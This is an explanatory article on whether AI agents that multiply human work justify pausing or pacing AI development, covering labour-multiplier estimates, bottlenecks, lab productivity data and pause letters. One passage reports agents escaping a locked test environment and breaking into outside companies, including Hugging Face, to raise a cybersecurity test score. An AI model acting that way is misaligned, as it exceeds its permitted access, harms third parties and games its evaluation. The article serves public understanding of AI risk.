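# Whether AI That Multiplies Human Work Thousands of Times Creates Risks That Justify a Pause

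## The argument and its background

AI companies now sell systems that write software, run experiments and handle office work with little supervision. A company can run as many copies as its computers will hold, and the copies can work at any hour, often faster than a person. A firm of a hundred people might get through the work of thousands. Some AI researchers, company leaders and public figures think such a jump in output would bring dangers faster than governments and safety researchers could deal with them. They conclude that the world should build the means to slow AI development, or should already be slowing it. Others expect a smaller jump, trust institutions to cope, think a slowdown would do more harm than good, or see no way to enforce one.

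### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a computer program that developers train rather than write line by line. In training, an automatic procedure uses enormous amounts of text, images or other data to adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output improves. This section concerns general-purpose models, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

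Compute, or computing power, means the specialised chips and chip time used to train AI models, test ideas for new ones and run finished models for users. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific report on AI safety.

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the company's shift from chatbots to agents. Until 2025 its staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot. Then agents began to write and edit whole files, and by 2026 they were also running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. One person can run many agents at once. OpenAI reported that by June 2026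 its heaviest internal users regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work done in a day.

How much agents can multiply work depends a good deal on whether they help a worker or replace one. If an engineer directs agents and reviews their code, the agents' useful output depends on how much that engineer can specify and check. Once customers accept an agent's finished work as it stands, output is limited by the supply of compute instead. The Remote Labor Index measures replacement in this stricter sense, using real freelance-style projects in fields such as architecture and game development. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the best agent of late 2025, now a year old, could fully automate only 2.5% of the projects, although models at the time already scored highly on narrower tests.

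### Effort, output and progress

The labour multiplier is how many times more work gets done with AI than the people involved could do alone. "Work" can mean three things here, and much of the public disagreement comes from people mistaking one meaning for another.

Effort is the hours that agents work. Output is finished code, experiments and completed tasks. Progress is the resulting rate of advance in science, the economy or AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, though an agent's hour is not necessarily worth a person's. Output, measured as experiments per active experimenter, was at a record high, but OpenAI adds that its compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI gives no figure for progress and warns that the overall pace probably won't keep up with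 these metrics.

Forecasts vary just as widely. Anthropic describes a plausible future in which a 100-person company does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. That would multiply output by 100 to 1,000, far more than the roughly fourfold gain its own research staff estimated for themselves in March 2026. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in effort. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mostly because experiments would still need compute and take time to run.

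Ryan Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), roughly estimated this gap. Suppose two fifths of AI progress comes from better software and three fifths from more hardware, and AI triples the labour going into software. Without other limits, software would advance three times as fast, but Greenblatt guesses that scarce compute removes a quarter of the gain, which leaves 2.5 times. Overall progress is then 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 × 1 = 1.6 times the old rate. A tenfold labour multiplier gives about 3.2 times the old rate.

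All of these are guesses, and Forethought found its five interviewees through its interviewers' professional contacts. Still, they show how someone can believe, without contradiction, that AI would multiply effort a thousandfold but progress less than tenfold. Even the lower figure is concerning, because at 2 to 20 times the usual pace, a decade of AI progress would take between six months and five years.

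### Pausing, pacing and the means to do either

A pause stops some defined part of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing limits the speed of development without stopping it. Either can be narrow. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks while the company tightened security, and other research continued.

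A pause mechanism is a rule, agreement or technical arrangement that pauses or paces AI development. It needs a trigger, a restriction, a way to check compliance and a condition for lifting the restriction. Similarly, Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Most public calls for a slowdown have included only one or two of these parts.

### How the demand arose

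The core idea dates to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage with a condition that others often omit, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Good also held that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", according to a selection of passages on organism.earth, so he was not asking for delay.

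The first mass call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. It would not have affected most AI work, including products already on the market. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

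No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. Two months later, he and other company leaders signed a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI that did not mention a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

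The same institute published a broader demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and numbered more than 134,000 by August 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell defending the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That description fits the first condition better than the second, since a perfectly safe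 system could still fail to win public support. The statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but provides for no inspector and no test for when a system is getting too close to superintelligence. The policy writer Dean Ball objected at the time that it gave no detail on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus is what gets people to work out the detail.

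By 2026, concern had shifted from the size of AI models to who or what was building them. *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, and its full form, in which a system designs its own successor without human direction. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a call for a global pause, which is more than Anthropic had asked for. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, thought the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take".

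Seven weeks later, on 28 July 2026, employees of several rival companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Altman, who had been sceptical in 2023, now said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

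The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities may then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

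A launch-day copy of the list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Willison noted that the count was 1,324 by early August. Mowshowitz cites a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which the signatories make up nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior people think, but rather weak evidence about the workforce as a whole. The signatories also disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants a coordinated slowdown in order "to survive", while a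 colleague who signed the same text opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for slowing down because of the labour multiplier has four premises:

1. The multiplier will be very large and will arrive fast.
2. It creates risks that are new, or that exceed what existing institutions can absorb.
3. Slowing down lowers those risks by more than it costs.
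4. A workable mechanism for slowing down exists.

Accepting one claim does not require accepting the next. A person can accept the first and deny the second on the ground that the world outside the laboratory does not speed up with the research. Anthropic itself observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates. If these delays slow the harms as well as the benefits, institutions may have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. Anthropic is not reassured, and the delays would do little to slow a harm that needs only computers, like the Hugging Face break-in.

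Good recognised early on both the explosion and the problem of control, but still wanted the machine built soon. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, also disagrees with the third premise. Howard thinks self-improving AI could create a dangerous imbalance of power, but would rather spread access to it as widely as possible than slow it down. OpenAI supplies another reason to doubt the premise, since an automated AI researcher can also work on safety and defences, so delay would postpone some of the protection as well as the danger.

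Many sympathisers do not accept the fourth premise. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China should hold back just because American laboratories did. Anthropic concedes much of the difficulty, acknowledging that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever keeps going while the others pause could take the lead.

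Using a mechanism today requires all four premises to hold today. Preparing one requires only that the first three have a fair chance of coming true and that work done now could make the fourth true later. Ball's record illustrates the difference. He faulted the 2025 statement for lacking detail, then signed the 2026 letter as an OpenAI employee, saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary but that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it". Anthropic says arms-control verification took decades to build, so if the first premise is right about speed, a government that waits for proof will have no mechanism ready when it gets that proof.

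Some critics oppose even preparing for a pause, because they fear that a pause mechanism built by today's leading companies would mainly hold back their competitors. From the other side, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but far too soft for 2026. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was small or very large. On this view, uncertainty about the argument's premises is itself a reason to stop, and asking only for the tools to pause wrongly places the burden of proof on those who want to stop.

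## How AI multiplies work: copies, speed and bottlenecks

People arrive at a figure like "thousands of times" by estimating how many people's work a company's computers could match if they ran AI agents around the clock, then dividing by the number of staff. The result is a multiple of effort, and output usually grows much less because almost every project has steps that agents cannot do or cannot speed up.

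### Where the extra work comes from

Most of the multiplication comes from copying. A trained model is a file of numbers, and any suitable computer that holds the file can run it. A company pays for training once, then adds copies for the price of chips and electricity. Some chips can run many copies at once. Wccftech reports tests by the chipmaker Nvidia in which its recent GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and the older H200 ran 1.4. Nvidia has an incentive to publish tests that make its new product look good, but a far smaller gain would still considerably increase the number of agents a company could run.

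Training a model also takes vastly more computation than running it for a day, so the machines that trained it can run a great many copies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to generate one token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word. The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 operations, which would be enough to generate between 170 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so that many operations would produce the equivalent of roughly 3 to 17 million years of human work, at 250 working days a year. The real figure would be lower, because chips generating text are often idle while data arrives from memory, and a model's token may be worth less than a person's.

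Copies can also run faster than people. Epoch AI puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI services, sets speeds of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for agents running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on what providers sell. The fastest is about 22 times the pace of human thought. Speed is most valuable when each step has to wait for the previous one, because extra copies don't help there. But speed and copies draw on the same chips. A machine that generates 1,800 tokens a second can run ninety agents at 20 tokens a second or at most ten at 180, so combining ninety agents with the top speed would double-count the machine's output.

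Working around the clock adds a factor of 4.2, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. In practice, an agent that stops at six in the evening to ask its supervisor a question sits idle until the next morning.

Falling costs enlarge the AI workforce every year. In *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026), David Roodman and Luke Emberson estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI gives the example of an hour of debugging, which might cost $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. However, the 13-fold fall applies to a level of ability that already exists, and the newest ability is expensive. According to Stewart, the same stock of chips could run 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 30 to 60 million of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

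Finally, what one copy learns can reach the others quickly, so a firm that teaches one agent its accounting system has in effect taught them all. New copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Developers can also quickly train specialised versions, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*.

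### Counting worker-equivalents

These factors fit into one formula:

worker-equivalents = (tokens per second available ÷ tokens per second of one person's work) × (168 ÷ 40) × share of output that is usable

The tokens available already include both copies and speed. Lower costs raise that number, and shared learning raises the usable share.

Most of the inputs come from Epoch AI's October 2025 study of OpenAI, which estimated how many tokens the company's models generated a day in two ways. The chips OpenAI used to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data, starting from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, suggested 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion a day, or 220 million a second.

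One person's work is harder to measure in tokens. An estimate based on thinking speed gives 8 tokens a second, but it assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At a middling value of 300,000, a person's work is equivalent to about 83 tokens a second, about ten times the estimate from thinking speed.

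Nobody has a good general measurement of the remaining factor, the usable share. Using half as a placeholder gives (220 million ÷ 83) × 4.2 × 0.5, or about 5.5 million worker-equivalents. Epoch AI's own median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch compared a 24-hour day with an 8-hour one, ignoring weekends, and counted only tasks that AI could already do.

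The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | New value | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.5 million |
| Tokens generated by the fleet | 10 trillion a day | 2.9 million |
| Tokens generated by the fleet | 100 trillion a day | 29 million |
| Tokens per second of one person's work | 8.3 (thinking speed) | 55 million |
| Tokens per second of one person's work | 278 (1 million an hour) | 1.7 million |
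| Working hours | 24-hour day against 8, no weekends | 4 million |
| Usable share | 100% | 11 million |
| Usable share | 2.5% | 280,000 |

The result depends heavily on the usable share and hardly at all on working hours, the only input anybody knows exactly. The 2.5% in the last row is the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index in late 2025, which is a harsh standard because it gives no credit for partly finished work. Agents have improved greatly since then, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee. Work below that standard can still be useful, but somebody has to fix it.

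Token counts can also mislead. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. Much of the agents' total was text they had already seen, because an agent rereads its instructions and history as it works. The formula needs newly generated tokens, so a company that used its total traffic instead would overcount its AI workforce by millions of workers.

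Epoch AI guesses that all the frontier developers together employed on the order of 10,000 people in 2025. Dividing OpenAI's 5.5 million worker-equivalents by that number gives 550 per person. Dividing the thinking-speed figure of 55 million gives 5,500, which is how a multiplier in the thousands arises. But most of that capacity was used to answer customers. If OpenAI had kept a tenth of it for its own projects, the 550 per person would have been 55.

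According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. If OpenAI's fleet of agents grew at the same rate, it would go from the equivalent of 5.5 million workers to 25 million in a year, even if the models didn't improve.

### Published estimates

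Older estimates started from the hardware used to train a model. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He got such a high number partly because he assumed a far larger training run than any company had attempted. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million such copies would match 10 to 100 million people working at normal speed.

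AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 as part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, expected a leading company to be able to run about a million copies of its AI agents at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. That would be equivalent to 50 million people thinking at a normal pace, or 210 million full-time employees, because the copies would also work nights and weekends.

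These forecasts differ so widely partly because they describe different kinds of AI worker. 80,000 Hours observes that nobody would bother to run hundreds of millions of unreliable agents, and that nobody knows how much compute each future worker will need. The AI 2027 scenario has a few thousand copies of its first, unreliable coding agent and hundreds of thousands of a later, superhuman one.

The most recent count, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), does not assume that AI becomes more capable. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run, and found that the chips could run about 33 to 171 million of today's best agents at once. Running nonstop,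 those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Cheaper models on the same chips could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

Li and Bye count every running agent as one worker, without adjusting for its speed or the quality of its work. They warn that slow construction of data centres could delay the chips' use. Their total covers the whole world and assumes that every chip runs agents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. A quarter of Li and Bye's total would still give these three companies 35 to 175 million workers.

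Demand for so much work is uncertain. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while recent revenue growth points to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They consider a glut of agents possible. For now, however, supply is short, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The two findings are compatible, since prices would fall in a glut and customers would find uses for agents that they cannot afford now.

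### Why a thousand workers do not produce a thousand times as much

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as far as the rest of the job allows. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the remainder takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose agents can do 80 hours of a 100-hour project a thousand times faster than people. Those 80 hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other 20 hours remain, so the project goes only about 5 times faster. If the agents can do 95% of the work, the project goes about 20 times faster, and at 99% it goes about 91 times faster. Making the agents faster would barely help, since even a million-fold speed-up on 80% of the work makes the project no more than 5 times faster.

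Under this law, the largest forecasts require people to do very little of the work themselves. For a 100-person company to do the work of 10,000, as Anthropic imagines, its staff could do at most 1% of each project. To do the work of 100,000, they could do at most 0.1%. The law also helps explain why the guesses in Forethought's interviews ranged from 2 to 20 times. It gives 2 times if half of the work speeds up and 20 times if 95% does.

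Sceptics can take too much comfort from this ceiling, because it rises as models improve and automate a larger share of the work. When that share is already high, a small increase has a large effect. Going from 80% to 85% lifts the ceiling from 5 to less than 7, but going from 95% to 99% lifts it from 20 to 100. A company could report modest gains for years and then see them multiply within a few model releases. People also reorganise work around tasks that have become easier. In Trammell's example of a robot factory, no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test each change before they know what to try next. An accurate simulator would let them run many of those tests at once, which would speed up some of the work that adding engineers cannot.

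Amdahl's law also overstates the speedup because it assumes that agents can divide the automated work perfectly. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the workforce raises output by 50%. Going from one worker to a thousand takes about ten doublings, so output would rise about 58 times (1.5 to the tenth power). Trammell thinks that even a steady return on every doubling is implausible, since there are only so many useful things to try at once.

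Copies of a single model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work because their identical training tends to give them the same ideas and make them overlook the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein working alongside Niels Bohr. He expects developers to make their agents more varied eventually, but says today's copies are much less diverse than a human team of the same size.

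Agents also have to coordinate. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair may be changing the same file or relying on each other's results. Agents have an advantage over people because they can read shared records in seconds, and Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But somebody still has to divide up the work and combine the results.

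The need for human checking also limits how much AI can multiply work. If a person needs 48 minutes to check work that would have taken eight hours to do, they can approve ten such pieces in an eight-hour day. Even with a thousand agents, each reviewer's output is multiplied only by ten, and the rest of the work waits in a queue. The company can have other agents do the checking, but copies of the same model may miss the same errors. Removing this bottleneck requires checks that are both automatic and trustworthy, which few kinds of work have.

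### Two proofs that suited a large team of agents

Mathematicians can check proofs with proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that test every step against the rules of logic. They seldom do this for long proofs, because the computer needs every step written out in full, including the many that human readers take for granted. Rewriting a proof this way is called formalisation.

In August 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised in Lean the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had completed in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says the formalisation was expected to take years. Dozens of agents working under one researcher finished it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped to build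 the project's software, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times the length of Lean's main library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no unproved placeholders.

If "years" means three years, the work went about a hundred times faster in calendar time. That figure isn't quite a labour multiplier, because the lone researcher relied on a human proof, a detailed plan that mathematicians had already drawn up, and a platform that at least four other people had built. The 13 million lines don't measure output very well either, since a shorter proof would have been just as good.

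Two months later the company Axiom Math completed a larger project, a computer-checked version of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of a class of algebraic structures, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Mathematicians spent decades classifying them, and the proof is 15,000 pages long, which Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* called unprecedented in the history of mathematics. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

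A participant in an online discussion of the Lean community (2024) had predicted this. They wrote that the classification would suit AI because its arguments are "far more low level" than those behind Fermat's Last Theorem, and that it would be "hopeless" to ask people to do it because the proof is so long. Length is much less of an obstacle to agents that can work on thousands of pages at once.

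Automatic checking did the most to make both projects possible. Nobody had to read 13 million lines, because Lean accepts valid steps and rejects invalid ones regardless of who wrote them. Failed attempts used compute but no reviewer's time, and agents could safely build on each other's work without any other reason to trust it. People still had to check that the statement of the final theorem matched what mathematicians mean by it, but that statement is short.

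The work was also easy to divide. Prove2Me, the platform behind the Fermat project, keeps a tree of mathematical statements and records which ones depend on which. Once a statement is in the tree, one agent can prove it while others use it in their own proofs, so agents can work on hundreds of steps at once. A route to the theorem was known to exist from the start, and no step depended on a laboratory result or a customer's decision. In terms of Amdahl's law, people had to do only a tiny share of the work.

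Of all ordinary jobs, software development comes closest to meeting these conditions, because programmers can write tests that run automatically. But a test catches only the faults its author thought to look for, and a program can pass every test and still do something its users never wanted.

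## What has been measured so far

The calculation for OpenAI's chips gave a multiple in the hundreds or thousands because it was based on what the chips could do. Measurements of what people get from agents are far lower. Most of the detailed measurements come from AI companies studying their own researchers, who have the newest models and spend much of their time on code, so if agents greatly multiply anyone's work, they should multiply theirs.

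### Hours of agent work

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, and until June the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Including the person's own work, that makes 4.1 days of effort for each day a person works.

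How much human work that effort equals depends partly on the agents' speed. If a person's work is equivalent to 83 tokens a second and agents run at 20 to 180 tokens a second, as in the previous section, 3.1 agent-workdays would equal 0.7 to 6.7 human workdays. The figure would be lower if the agents spent part of the time waiting for experiments to finish.

Use also varies widely from person to person. OpenAI reports that its median researcher now uses more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices it charges customers, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the highest bills had reached $23,000 a day by November. Across the whole company, the heaviest 1% of daily users get 60 hours of agent work a day,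 the equivalent of seven and a half eight-hour workdays.

All of this measures how much AI the researchers use, and OpenAI's data cover most but not all of that use. Spending on tokens is a poor measure of their value, because a researcher who does not pay the bill has little reason to stop an agent whose work is barely useful.

### Code and completed tasks

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that passed review and was merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years.

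Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that AI models tend to write longer code for the same function. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Code is also only part of a researcher's job. Suppose it is half, and that output grows with the square root of the amount of code, as in a standard economic model where the other half stays fixed. Eight times the code then gives 2.8 times the output. If half of that code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles.

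People also take on different work when it takes less time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long. The company gained a more reliable service, which may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

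To get around this problem, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was the fourfold gain mentioned earlier. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question. METR (2026) was more critical of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, saying it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. By November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Either their productivity tripled in eight months, or these self-assessments are very imprecise, or both.

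Success rates avoid some of the problems with counting lines of code. In its November follow-up, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which involves writing software to run finished models efficiently.

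Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is of no use. At a success rate of 23%, a person who hands the task to an agent first still spends 2.8 hours on it on average, so delegation is hardly worthwhile. At 46% the average falls to 2.1 hours, which makes the person 1.4 times as fast, and at 79% the person is about 2.7 times as fast. The doubling since March may therefore have made a larger difference to researchers than the percentages suggest, but on these assumptions the gain is still far below tenfold.

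The rates can also mislead because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the agents look better than they are. If they respond to better agents by trying harder tasks, the rate can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI's September figures group tasks by estimated difficulty, which helps, but an AI classifier sorted and graded the tasks, and the results leave out those with an uncertain outcome. Even among the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, more than half needed a person to step in at least once.

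Anthropic reports a higher rate, 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and the tasks were different, so the two companies' rates are weak evidence of which has the better agents.

The most striking results come from tasks that a computer can score, as with the Lean proofs. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, two researchers spent a week on the AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem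 and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Agents are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models, which could not see what happened later, to suggest a next step. A judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a very small share of what agents write. To multiply its output by a hundred, a company would need agents to do much more of the planning.

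### Trials with a comparison group

METR's 2025 trial compared similar tasks done with and without AI, which none of these company figures do. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 19% longer with AI, but believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

This result is out of date as a measure of AI because the trial used tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reports that its later data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models, but cautions that the trial method no longer works well. Developers in such a trial must do some of their work without AI. Those who rely on agents may refuse to take part, or may leave out the tasks where agents help them most, and both would make AI look less useful than it is.

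The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in March, their fourfold gain would have been about 2.7-fold. The error may well have changed since the trial, but the result is still a good reason not to take a figure like 12 at face value.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

Progress is harder to measure than code because it has no agreed unit. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

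METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

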